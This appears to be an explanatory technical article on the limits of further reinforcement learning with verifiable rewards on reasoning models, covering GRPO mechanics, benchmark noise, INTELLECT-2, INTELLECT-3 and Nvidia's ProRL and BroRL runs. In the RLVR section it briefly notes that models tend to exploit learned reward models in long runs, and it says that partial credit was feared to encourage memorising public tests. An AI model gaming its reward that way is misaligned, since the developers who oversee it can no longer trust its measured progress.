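# Limits of further reinforcement learning on reasoning models that have already had a lot of it

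## How reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at length, before it gives an answer. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, a program checks the answers, and an algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. When a model that has already had a lot of this training gets more, its reward on the training problems usually rises while its scores on other tests barely change. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues found this in *INTELLECT-2* (2025) when they trained Alibaba's QwQ-32B further.

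Most of the public evidence on this effect comes from small open models, which outside researchers can afford to retrain. Interpreting this evidence requires some knowledge of how a model was trained before the experiment and how the algorithm handles problems the model already solves.

### The training pipeline

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network with random weights learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a whole training pipeline at the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Mid-training then continued next-token prediction on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. A shorter stage extended the length of text the model could handle. These stages took about 47 of the 56 days needed to train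 the 32-billion-parameter model, and everything after them took nine. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives similar proportions for a more recent model, with 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining and about 100 billion of mid-training.

The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but follows instructions unreliably. Its training data may already include a lot of worked reasoning. The Olmo team deliberately added instructions and thinking traces to the mid-training mix. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *DeepSeek-R1* that the web pages used to train their base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They thought that exposure to reasoning text in pretraining helped the base model produce plausible candidate solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Any claim that reinforcement learning taught a base model something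 new has to account for the reasoning already in its training data.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate written solutions. When a stronger model wrote the solutions, this is also called distillation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) shows that pretraining and SFT both raise the log-probability of every token in an example with the same weight, so only the data differ. The eight-stage recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) used about nine million examples for SFT. The paper says that SFT should supply, among other things, broad subject coverage and answers in a format that the checking program can parse before reinforcement learning starts. Some developers also add preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, although *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that pipelines for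 reasoning models often skip it.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is usually the last stage of training. For a mathematics problem, a checker compares the final answer with a known one, and for a programming problem, it runs the code against test cases. Guo and colleagues preferred these rule-based checks to a learned reward model for reasoning tasks because, in long runs, the model being trained tends to exploit the reward model.

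The order of SFT and reinforcement learning varies. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning straight from the base model, and its accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek ran SFT followed by reinforcement learning twice, and the published scores for each stage hint at diminishing returns. AIME accuracy rose from 59.0% to 74.0% in the first reinforcement learning stage but only from 78.1% to 79.8% in the last. Guo and colleagues called the final gains in mathematics and code marginal and attributed this to the amount of earlier reasoning-specific training. However, the model's rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, still rose from 1,746 to 2,029 in the last stage. That stage also included general instructions and rewards for helpfulness, so its results don't isolate the effect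 of more RLVR.

A heavily RL-trained model is one that has already been through a long RLVR stage, such as QwQ-32B or Nvidia's much smaller ProRL-1.5B-v2. A distilled model's output can look much the same, with equally long chains of working, but the model learned to produce them by imitation. For example, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B come from the same Qwen 2.5 base model, but QwQ-32B went through RLVR itself, while the distilled model learned from solutions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. A large gain from RLVR on a base or distilled model may therefore be one that a heavily RL-trained model already has.

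### One GRPO update

Most of the experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced GRPO as an alternative that takes less computation than an older algorithm, which needed a second network to estimate how well an answer was going. GRPO instead compares the model's answers to the same problem with one another. One update on a single problem works as follows.

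1. The model samples N complete answers, known as rollouts. DeepSeek used N = 16 for R1.
2. The checker gives each rollout a reward r of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The algorithm computes an advantage for each rollout: A = (r − μ) / σ, where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation.
4. The algorithm raises the probability of every token in the rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

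If 12 of the 16 rollouts in a group are correct, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If 15 are correct, the advantages are +0.26 and −3.87. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives the general formula, in which a correct rollout's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct answers in the group. The rarer outcome always carries the larger weight per rollout. All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so when a rollout blunders but reaches the correct answer by luck, training reinforces the blunder too.

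The algorithm also includes two restraints, clipping and a KL penalty. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set fraction, commonly 20%, from its value when the model produced the rollouts. The KL penalty grows as the model's token probabilities drift from those of a frozen reference copy. Some teams drop this penalty. *DAPO* (Yu et al., 2025) argued that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway.

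### Groups that carry no signal

If all N rollouts for a problem are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the group mean. Every advantage is then zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the update except through any KL penalty. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, this happens with probability pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ. The formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p, so it happens as often with a problem that the model nearly always solves as with one that it nearly always fails.

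| Chance of solving the problem | 4 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.003% | about 0% |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 41% | 2.8% | about 0% |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 66% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 81% | 44% | 3.8% |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 96% | 85% | 53% |

Larger groups help much more on problems of medium difficulty than on very easy or very hard ones. On easy problems, the model also learns less from the groups that contain a mistake. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, point out that the expected size of the update scales with √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. This factor is 0.5 at p = 0.5, 0.22 at p = 0.95 and 0.10 at p = 0.99.

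A model's average accuracy on the training set understates how much training signal is lost, because some problems are harder than others. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, measured this with Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In one logged run with groups of four, 69% of the groups gave no signal because 55% were all wrong and 14% were all correct. Across seven such runs, accuracy rose only from 25.5% to an average of 28.4%. With groups of eight, it reached 81.7%. Larger groups also use more rollouts, so a comparison that keeps groups of four is more informative. When the team replaced the group mean with a fixed standard, +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, uniform groups counted too and accuracy reached 73.8%, which shows that in this case the model could still improve when standard training stalled.

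In most of the wasted groups in that run, every answer was wrong. Once a model has become good at its training set, most wasted groups are instead ones in which every answer is right. Kim and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a distilled model that had not been trained with RLVR. The model solved 2,455 problems on every attempt and failed another 2,147 only one to seven times. About 61% of the data set was therefore close to useless for GRPO before the first update.

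When Yu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B, the share of problems with only correct rollouts rose steadily during the run. They responded with dynamic sampling, which discards groups of rollouts that are all correct or all wrong and draws new groups until the batch is full. Added to their other changes, it raised the AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%. Dynamic sampling cannot make the problems harder, so the model has to generate more answers to fill each batch as more problems become easy.

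The model never succeeds on problems at the other extreme. *What Broke & Why* notes that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". The fixed standard that Nie and colleagues tested eases this limit slightly. Lowering the probability of wrong answers leaves more for right ones, and they prove that this raises the chance of at least one success in a group. The proof assumes that p is above zero, so it covers rare solutions but not ones the model never produces.

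### Pass@k, entropy and transfer

Ordinary accuracy does not distinguish problems a model rarely solves from problems it never solves, so researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For one problem, pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. For a benchmark, pass@k is the average over all problems. Because p is unknown in practice, researchers usually estimate a problem's pass@k by sampling n answers, counting the c correct ones, and computing 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

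Pass@1 is accuracy. At large k, pass@k approaches coverage, the share of problems that the model can solve at all within many attempts. A problem that the model solves with probability p = 0.01 per attempt adds almost nothing to pass@1 but has a 63% chance of being solved at least once in 100 attempts. Two models can have the same pass@1 of 50% and differ widely at k = 16. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest stays at 50%, while one with an even chance on every problem reaches nearly 100%. In the experiment by Nie and colleagues, training with the fixed standard raised pass@1 by 11.9 points and pass@100 by only 2.2, which suggests that it mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve in some attempts.

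Policy entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained). At each position it equals −Σ π(v) log π(v), where π(v) is the probability of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Researchers report the average over positions. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 choice has an entropy of 0.06. In their first GRPO runs, Yu and colleagues saw entropy fall quickly, until the rollouts in some groups were nearly identical. This fall is called entropy collapse, and it worsens the problem of missing signal because near-identical rollouts tend to get identical rewards.

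The DAPO paper attributes part of the fall in entropy during training to clipping. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping takes effect, whereas one at 0.9 can rise almost to certainty. Unusual reasoning steps therefore become more likely only slowly, even when they lead to correct answers. Raising the upper limit to 28% kept entropy higher.

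Test problems are in-distribution if they are of the same kind as the training problems, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they differ in some stated way. Transfer is the change in performance on tasks that were not part of the training, and it can be negative. Papers vary widely in how far their tests are from the training data. Shao and colleagues applied GRPO to an instruction-tuned mathematics model, using only questions related to GSM8K and MATH, and counted every other benchmark as out-of-domain. The model improved on all of them, including the Chinese-language ones. But they were all mathematics tests, and the starting model had no earlier reinforcement learning. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether more mathematics training would help a heavily RL-trained model with other tasks, such as following instructions.

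### The main benchmarks

Four benchmarks recur in the experiments.

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. Each year's two papers hold 30 problems in all, with whole-number answers.
- LiveCodeBench consists of competitive programming problems with their publication dates, which lets testers choose problems newer than a model's training data. Its fifth release has 880.
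- GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level.
- IFEval has 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format.

Small differences in AIME scores are hard to interpret because the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points. A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so Yu and colleagues ran the whole set 32 times and averaged the scores. Averaging reduces the noise from sampling, but the result still depends on which 30 problems were on the test. A gain of two points on one year's AIME amounts to less than one additional problem solved.

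## INTELLECT-2: more training on QwQ-32B

Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, in May 2025. The team mainly wanted to show that contributors around the world could share the work of reinforcement learning on their own computers. They started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which had already had a lot of RLVR, so the project also tested what more of the same training would do. The training reward rose clearly. Scores on four reasoning benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points, and the score for instruction following fell by 1.9.

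### QwQ-32B's earlier training

Alibaba's Qwen team built QwQ-32B on the base model Qwen2.5-32B (Alibaba, 2025). The QwQ-32B model card lists both SFT and reinforcement learning after pretraining. The team described two stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage used RLVR only on mathematics and code, and performance in both domains kept improving throughout.

Qwen then trained the model for a small number of further steps to improve its general abilities, with rewards from a learned reward model and some rule-based checks. This improved instruction following, agreement with human preferences and performance on agent tasks, without a significant drop in mathematics or code performance.

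QwQ-32B had therefore already trained on the two kinds of task that INTELLECT-2 would use. Some of its skill at following instructions came from a late stage of training that Prime Intellect did not repeat. Qwen's announcement does not give the number of training steps or name the problems, so outsiders cannot tell how close the model was to saturation when Prime Intellect began training it.

### Data, rewards and settings

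Jaghouar and colleagues assembled 285,000 problems, 259,000 in mathematics and 26,000 in Python programming. To remove easy ones, they sampled eight answers to each problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and kept only the problems it solved at most 75% of the time. This kind of filtering had helped when they trained the 7B model. QwQ-32B is much stronger, so many of the remaining problems were probably easy for it. During training, they also applied a filter much like DAPO's dynamic sampling.

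Programs had to pass every test case to earn the reward for correctness, because the team feared that partial credit would encourage the model to memorise the public tests. A separate length reward was meant to let users control how long the model reasons. Each prompt told the model how many tokens to think for, and the total reward was

r = r_task − 0.0003 × |l_target − l|

where r_task is the reward for correctness, l_target the requested length and l the actual length, both in tokens. A correct answer that missed its target by 1,000 tokens lost 0.3. A miss of about 3,300 tokens cancelled the whole reward for being correct. The two goals could therefore conflict when a hard problem needed more reasoning than its target allowed. In the main run the targets ranged from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens. A second run, intended to produce a more economical model, used targets of 1,000 to 4,000.

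The main settings were:

- 16 rollouts for each of 256 problems, or 4,096 rollouts per step
- eight updates to the weights per step, each on 512 rollouts
- a learning rate, which scales the size of each update, of 3 × 10⁻⁷
- a KL coefficient of 0.001, which makes the KL penalty weak
- a maximum length of about 32,000 tokens

Sending new weights to all the contributors took 14 minutes on average, so the rollouts came from a version of the model at least two steps old. This delay is unlikely to explain the small gains, because a delay of up to four steps made no difference to the reward curve in a trial with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

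The experiments lasted two weeks, and each training step took about 21 minutes. If the team ran its two main runs one after the other, they totaled at most about 960 steps. At 256 problems per step, that is about 245,000 problems, fewer than the data set contains. The model can't have gone over the same problems many times, so repetition is unlikely to explain the small benchmark gains. The training reward also mostly measured performance on problems that were new to the run, although QwQ-32B may have seen some of them in its earlier training.

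### Benchmark results

The reward for correct answers rose significantly in both runs. Jaghouar and colleagues compared INTELLECT-2 with QwQ-32B using the same evaluation software with its default settings. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their scores and the size of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change | Change in problems | Approximate standard error of the change |
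|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 | 0.7 of 30 | 7.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 | 0.03 of 30 | 8.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 | 15 of 880 | 1.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 | 1 of 198 | 3.4 |
| IFEval | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 | 10 of 541 | 1.6 |

These changes are small compared with the differences that post-training can produce in the same pretrained model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which is also based on Qwen 2.5, scored 11 points lower than QwQ-32B on LiveCodeBench and 11.4 points lower on IFEval.

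### How much of the change could be noise

The standard errors in the table follow a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). A benchmark score contains prediction noise, from variation in a model's answers to the same question, and data noise, from the choice of questions. Comparing two models on the same questions removes part of the data noise, since the same questions tend to be hard for both. Across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, Wang found that when each model answers each question once, the standard error of the difference between their scores is usually close to √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy of one model and N is the number of questions.

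For IFEval, this gives a standard error of √(0.834 × 0.166 / 541), or 1.6 percentage points. The drop of 1.9 points is about 1.2 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.0 to +1.2 points. The LiveCodeBench interval is equally wide, from −1.4 to +4.8 points, assuming the team used all 880 problems. Both intervals include zero, so neither change is statistically significant.

A single attempt at AIME's 30 problems can only produce a multiple of 3.3%, so scores such as 78.8 and 64.9 must be averages over several attempts. Averaging makes the true standard errors smaller than those in the table, but they are probably still too large to distinguish INTELLECT-2's gain of 2.2 points from noise. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) evaluated *Olmo 3*'s 7B reasoning model, whose AIME 2024 scores are nearly as high, three times with only the random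 seed changed. The same checkpoint scored 67.9, 70.8 and 71.7, even though each score was an average over eight answers per problem. That spread of 3.8 points is larger than INTELLECT-2's gain.

Single attempts vary far more. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) gives a range of 30% to 70% on AIME 2025 for one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B.

All four reasoning scores rose. If each were equally likely to rise or fall, this would happen one time in 16, so the pattern is weak evidence of a small real improvement. Sampling more answers per question would help settle this. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that averaging over repeated answers cuts the standard error of a paired comparison from 4 points to between 1 and 2. If repeated testing also halved the error on IFEval, a drop of 1.9 points would be significant. The published scores rule out a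 large gain on LiveCodeBench or IFEval, but they can't show whether INTELLECT-2 is slightly better at reasoning or slightly worse at following instructions.

Small gains on AIME are also common in models with no earlier reinforcement learning. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) retested several models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. On AIME 2024, the reported improvements fell within the distilled model's own variation across random seeds. Across nine models, scores on small benchmarks varied by 5 to 15 points from seed to seed, and the paper recommended averaging at least ten runs. A small gain after further training is therefore not enough to show that earlier RLVR had used up the room for improvement.

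### Differences in the test conditions

Jaghouar and colleagues tested INTELLECT-2 with an extra instruction in every prompt to think for 10,000 tokens, but tested QwQ-32B with its default prompt, so the two models' scores are not quite comparable. The extra instruction might lower the IFEval score by itself. Testing QwQ-32B with the same instruction would have shown how much of the difference came from the prompt.

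The length reward also makes the training results harder to interpret. INTELLECT-2 did not learn to meet its length targets, and the team thought the runs were too short for this. The length penalty still affected every update, and without a run that rewarded only correct answers, it is impossible to say whether the penalty held back gains in reasoning. The rise in training reward may also overstate the general improvement in reasoning, because some of it could have come from learning to reason well under a length instruction. Every training prompt contained one, and it was probably unfamiliar to QwQ-32B. The benchmarks would not capture this improvement because QwQ-32B was tested without the instruction.

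### The team's explanations

In their paper and in Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025), the team wrote that QwQ-32B's extensive earlier reinforcement learning had made broad improvement difficult. They thought stronger gains would probably require a better base model, or better data and training environments. In the paper, they also attributed the drop in the IFEval score to training only on mathematics and code. These explanations are plausible, but the team did not test them separately with ablations, experiments that change one factor and keep the rest fixed.

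The explanation based on earlier reinforcement learning fits how GRPO works, since a model that already solves most of its training problems gets less signal from them. A natural test would be to apply the same recipe to QwQ-32B's distilled counterpart, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. If the distilled model started from a similar score and improved much more on new problems, earlier RLVR would be the likely cause of QwQ-32B's smaller improvement. The starting scores need to be similar because the distilled model begins 11 points lower on LiveCodeBench, which by itself gives it more room to improve.

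The call for a better base model is ambiguous. The team used "base model" for any model a run starts from, including QwQ-32B, and gave Qwen3 as an example of a better one. They could have meant a model with stronger pretraining, whose knowledge reinforcement learning could draw on, or a better finished reasoning model. The two readings lead to different predictions, because a finished model with better scores might have even less to gain if it had also been through more RLVR.

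The team's use of a 7B model to choose problems gives the data explanation some indirect support, because a problem's difficulty for a 7B model is a poor guide to its difficulty for a much stronger 32B model. Filtering during training could not make up for a shortage of suitable problems. However, harder mathematics problems would not necessarily have improved scores on a test like IFEval.

The team's explanation of the IFEval result is credible given how QwQ-32B was trained. Qwen had used a separate stage of reinforcement learning to improve instruction following, and further training on mathematics and code may have undone some of that improvement. However, a drop of ten prompts is weak evidence for this, and experiments on other models provide stronger evidence.

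### Unstable training

Jaghouar and colleagues also found that QwQ-32B was harder to train than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They compared models of several sizes on the MATH data set and tracked the gradient norm, which measures how strongly a batch of rollouts pushes on the model's weights. The norm stayed stable in the smaller models but grew during training in both 32B models, and QwQ-32B diverged earlier. In runs that failed, the policy entropy typically fell at first and began to rise after about 150 steps, and the model collapsed soon afterwards.

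The team traced some of the instability to a gap in GRPO's clipping, which does not limit the update when a token in a wrong answer has become more likely since the model generated that answer. The update to make the token less likely grows in proportion to the ratio between its new and old probabilities, which can reach a hundred or more. Capping this ratio at 4 made training much more stable. The team also scaled down any update whose gradient norm exceeded 0.1, which delayed collapse but did not rule it out. A stronger KL penalty also delayed collapse but slowed learning.

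The INTELLECT-2 paper suggests that QwQ-32B's earlier RLVR may have made it more fragile, and that models may become harder to train stably with each round of reward optimisation. A difference in pretraining cannot be the reason, since both 32B models come from Qwen 2.5. But the comparison involves only two models, and QwQ-32B also had different SFT data and a later stage with a learned reward model, either of which could also affect stability.

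If the hypothesis is right, instability could limit further gains even when the model still has something to learn. The team had to limit the model's updates tightly to keep the run from collapsing, and such limits also restrict how far a model can change in two weeks. So small benchmark gains might reflect cautious training as much as a lack of room to improve.

### A similar difficulty in theoretical physics

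Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) had similar difficulty in physics. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, they used Google's Gemini models to write problems whose answers a program could check. The model being trained had to write its answer as a Python function, and the program compared the function's output with a reference solution on several inputs.

In their main experiment, they used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled model that had not itself been trained with RLVR, on about 1,000 easy problems with 32 rollouts per problem.

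| Test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy synthetic problems | 39.4% | 54.1% |
| Medium synthetic problems | 26.7% | 43.2% |
| Hard synthetic problems | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Problems adapted from physics papers | 19.1% | 25.0% |
| Problems adapted from textbooks and courses | 8.8% | 14.4% |

The gain on the easy problems is about 2.7 times the standard error that Wang's rule gives for a test of 80 questions, and the team's repeated sampling makes the actual error smaller. The team chose the final checkpoint by its score on the easy set, which somewhat inflates that result. But the similar gain on medium problems, which were not in the training data, suggests the effect is real. On TPBench, a private benchmark of theoretical physics problems written by people, accuracy rose by 5.7 points to 31.4%.

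Woodward and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a smaller but newer reasoning model, and had difficulty improving its performance. They suspected that the model had too little capacity and was already "extremely optimized", so that it could not specialise in physics without losing some of its broader reasoning ability.

This agrees with the earlier-training explanation for INTELLECT-2 and extends the problem to a subject that was probably rare in the model's previous reinforcement learning. The evidence is weak because the two models differ in size as well as in training, and a 4B model might fail to improve because it is small. "Extremely optimized" also covers more than RLVR, since a small model can reach a high level by distillation from a larger one. A stronger test would use the same physics problems to train two versions of one model, one that had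 been through a long RLVR stage and one that had not.

### INTELLECT-3 started from a base model

Prime Intellect started its next large model from a base model instead, as Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) describe in *INTELLECT-3*. The base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 106 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion of them for each token. The team first carried out two stages of SFT, largely on solutions from DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1. They then gave the model its first reinforcement learning.

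The team also trained INTELLECT-3 on a wider range of tasks, covering mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, web research and software engineering. The software engineering tasks involved fixing bugs in real code repositories. Each step again used 16 rollouts for each of 256 problems. The team estimated the difficulty of most problems with 4B Qwen3 models and stopped sampling any problem once INTELLECT-3 solved it on every attempt.

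INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8% on AIME 2024, 88.0% on AIME 2025 and 74.4% on GPQA-Diamond. GLM-4.5-Air, which Z.ai post-trained from the same base model, scored 84.6%, 82.0% and 73.3%. The gap was larger on LiveCodeBench v6, where INTELLECT-3 scored 69.3% and GLM-4.5-Air scored 61.5%. The two models differ in their entire post-training, so these scores do not show how much reinforcement learning added to INTELLECT-3 after supervised fine-tuning.

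The scores during training are more relevant to saturation. The team tested the model every 15 steps on five benchmarks, including AIME, LiveCodeBench and GPQA. The training reward and benchmark scores were generally still rising when the run ended. Senghaas and colleagues concluded that more reinforcement learning would keep bringing high returns.

This is consistent with QwQ-32B's earlier RLVR having been the main obstacle for INTELLECT-2. But the obstacle could also have been narrow data, a weaker pretrained model or unstable training, because Prime Intellect changed all of these at once. The question of instruction following also remains open, because the team's main results do not include IFEval or a similar test, although the SFT data included 54,000 instruction-following examples.

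Prime Intellect said in its *INTELLECT-3* announcement that it was continuing the run with more agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, and that it expected gains across a wider range of abilities. The resulting model, INTELLECT-3.1, had additional reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, software engineering and agentic tasks. Like INTELLECT-2, it started from a model that had already been through large-scale RLVR, but its model card (*INTELLECT-3.1*, 2025) gives no benchmark scores from before or after the extra training.

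## A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained until it stopped improving

A much smaller model from Nvidia is better documented publicly than QwQ-32B. Nvidia trained it with RLVR for 3,000 steps on five kinds of task, by which point more of the same training improved it very little. Researchers then continued training from that checkpoint in three separate runs. One kept the recipe unchanged, another sampled 512 rollouts per problem instead of 16, and the third used new problems that became harder as the model improved. All three started with the same weights, so differences between them must come from the data, the recipe or chance.

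### The ProRL recipe

The model began as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a distilled model that had not itself been trained with RLVR. Nvidia called its training recipe ProRL, for prolonged reinforcement learning. Its report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) lists about 136,000 training problems.

| Domain | Problems | Source | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40,000 | Competition problems | Right or wrong |
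| Code | 24,000 | Programming contests | Share of test cases passed |
| Science | 25,000 | Problems extracted from existing texts | Right or wrong |
| Logic puzzles | 37,000 | Reasoning Gym, a program that generates puzzles of 96 kinds | Partial credit |
| Instruction following | 10,000 | Synthetic prompts in the style of IFEval | Partial credit |

Nvidia trained the model using GRPO with dynamic sampling and a raised upper clipping limit, both taken from DAPO. Each step used 16 rollouts for each of 256 problems. Nvidia also kept a weak KL penalty, which it found stabilised training and helped keep entropy up. In a long run, however, the penalty can come to outweigh the reward, so that the model almost stops changing. Nvidia therefore periodically replaced the penalty's frozen reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained and reset the optimiser's state.

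Nvidia trained the model in eight consecutive runs and changed something whenever progress faltered. Validation scores fell at the end of the first run, and resetting the reference model was enough to raise them again. The third run added the instruction-following data and ended when the model began to repeat itself without stopping. A penalty for unfinished answers fixed that, but by the end of the fifth run the gains were levelling off. Nvidia then doubled the rollouts per problem to 32 and reset the reference model twice more, and scores improved again. The model had therefore already recovered from one plateau before it reached the better-known one at 3,000 steps.

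These eight runs took about 16,000 GPU hours. Compared with the distilled model, average accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in code, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in instruction following and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Most of the tests were of the same kinds as the training problems. Nvidia also used parts of the tests, including AIME 2024, to decide when to intervene, which probably inflates the results a little.

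A revised recipe, ProRL v2, produced the 3,000-step checkpoint ProRL-1.5B-v2. The recipe reset the reference model every 200 to 500 steps and turned a penalty for long answers on and off at intervals. Nvidia's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reported that performance was still improving with more steps. It also claimed that long training had made new problems solvable, a claim that only tests with repeated sampling can settle.

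### The same recipe continued

Nvidia's own researchers soon described the 3,000-step checkpoint as saturated. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued the ProRL recipe from that checkpoint for another 535 steps and compared the result with a new method. The table combines the paper's scores with two rows from Nvidia's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, for the 2,000-step model and a longer BroRL run. Computing time starts at the 3,000-step checkpoint and is the reported duration multiplied by 64, the number of H100s (Nvidia's data-centre GPUs) the team used.

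| Model | Added H100 hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 2,000 steps | – | 60.14 | 51.43 | 59.06 |
| ProRL v2, 3,000 steps | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| Same recipe, 225 more steps | 3,600 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| Same recipe, 535 more steps | 8,600 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 rollouts, 134 more steps | 7,900 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 rollouts, 191 more steps | 11,100 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |
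| 512 rollouts, 419 more steps | 25,200 | 63.66 | 56.64 | 63.40 |

With the recipe unchanged, all three scores rose slightly over the first 225 steps. Between steps 225 and 535, mathematics fell by 0.06 points and Reasoning Gym by 0.65. Liu and colleagues call this stagnation and degradation, which is fair for Reasoning Gym but too strong for mathematics. All three scores stayed above those of the 3,000-step checkpoint. Code was still rising, and faster per step than between steps 2,000 and 3,000, so not every domain had plateaued.

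Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) report in *RLVE* that the original training took more than 20,000 H100 hours. They tested a checkpoint trained for another 3,600 hours and found an average gain of 0.49 points across six benchmarks, three of which also count towards the mathematics average of Liu and colleagues. The checkpoint came from Nvidia, and its computing time matches that of the 225-step row in the table, so both papers probably report results from the same run and this is not independent confirmation.

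### BroRL: 512 rollouts per problem

BroRL (broadened reinforcement learning) keeps the ProRL data and raises the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 512. The simplest argument for this is that more rollouts give the model a better chance of solving a hard problem at least once. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 rollouts all fail about 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶), and the problem usually contributes nothing to training. With 512 rollouts, that chance falls to about 0.6% (0.99⁵¹²). But if the model solves a problem only once in 10,000 attempts, even 512 rollouts all fail 95% of the time.

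Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. They treat an answer as a single token, some tokens being correct and the rest wrong, and calculate how one update changes Q, the total probability of all the correct tokens:

ΔQ = (η/N) × [(R₊ − S)(1 − Q)A + (S − R₋)QB + S(QU₋ − (1 − Q)U₊)]

Here η is the learning rate, N is the number of rollouts, and R₊ and R₋ are the rewards for correct and wrong tokens. S is the sum of the sampled tokens' rewards, each weighted by the token's probability. A and B are the sums of the squared probabilities of the sampled correct and sampled wrong tokens, and U₊ and U₋ are the same sums for the correct and wrong tokens that no rollout sampled.

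- The first comes from correct tokens in the sample. The update makes them more likely, and part of that probability comes from wrong tokens, so the term is never negative.
- The second comes from wrong tokens in the sample. The update makes them less likely, and correct tokens receive part of what they lose. This term is never negative either.
- The third comes from tokens outside the sample, and it can have either sign. When S is positive, the update pushes all these tokens down, including the correct ones. If the correct tokens that the sample missed are concentrated in a few likely candidates, the loss can outweigh the gains from the first two terms.

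With more rollouts, fewer likely tokens go unsampled. A token with probability p contributes p²(1 − p)ᴺ on average to the third term's sums, where N is the number of rollouts. For p = 0.01, going from 16 to 512 rollouts cuts this contribution by more than 99%. In a simulation with 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct, training with small samples made some correct tokens less likely. This stopped happening when the samples were very large.

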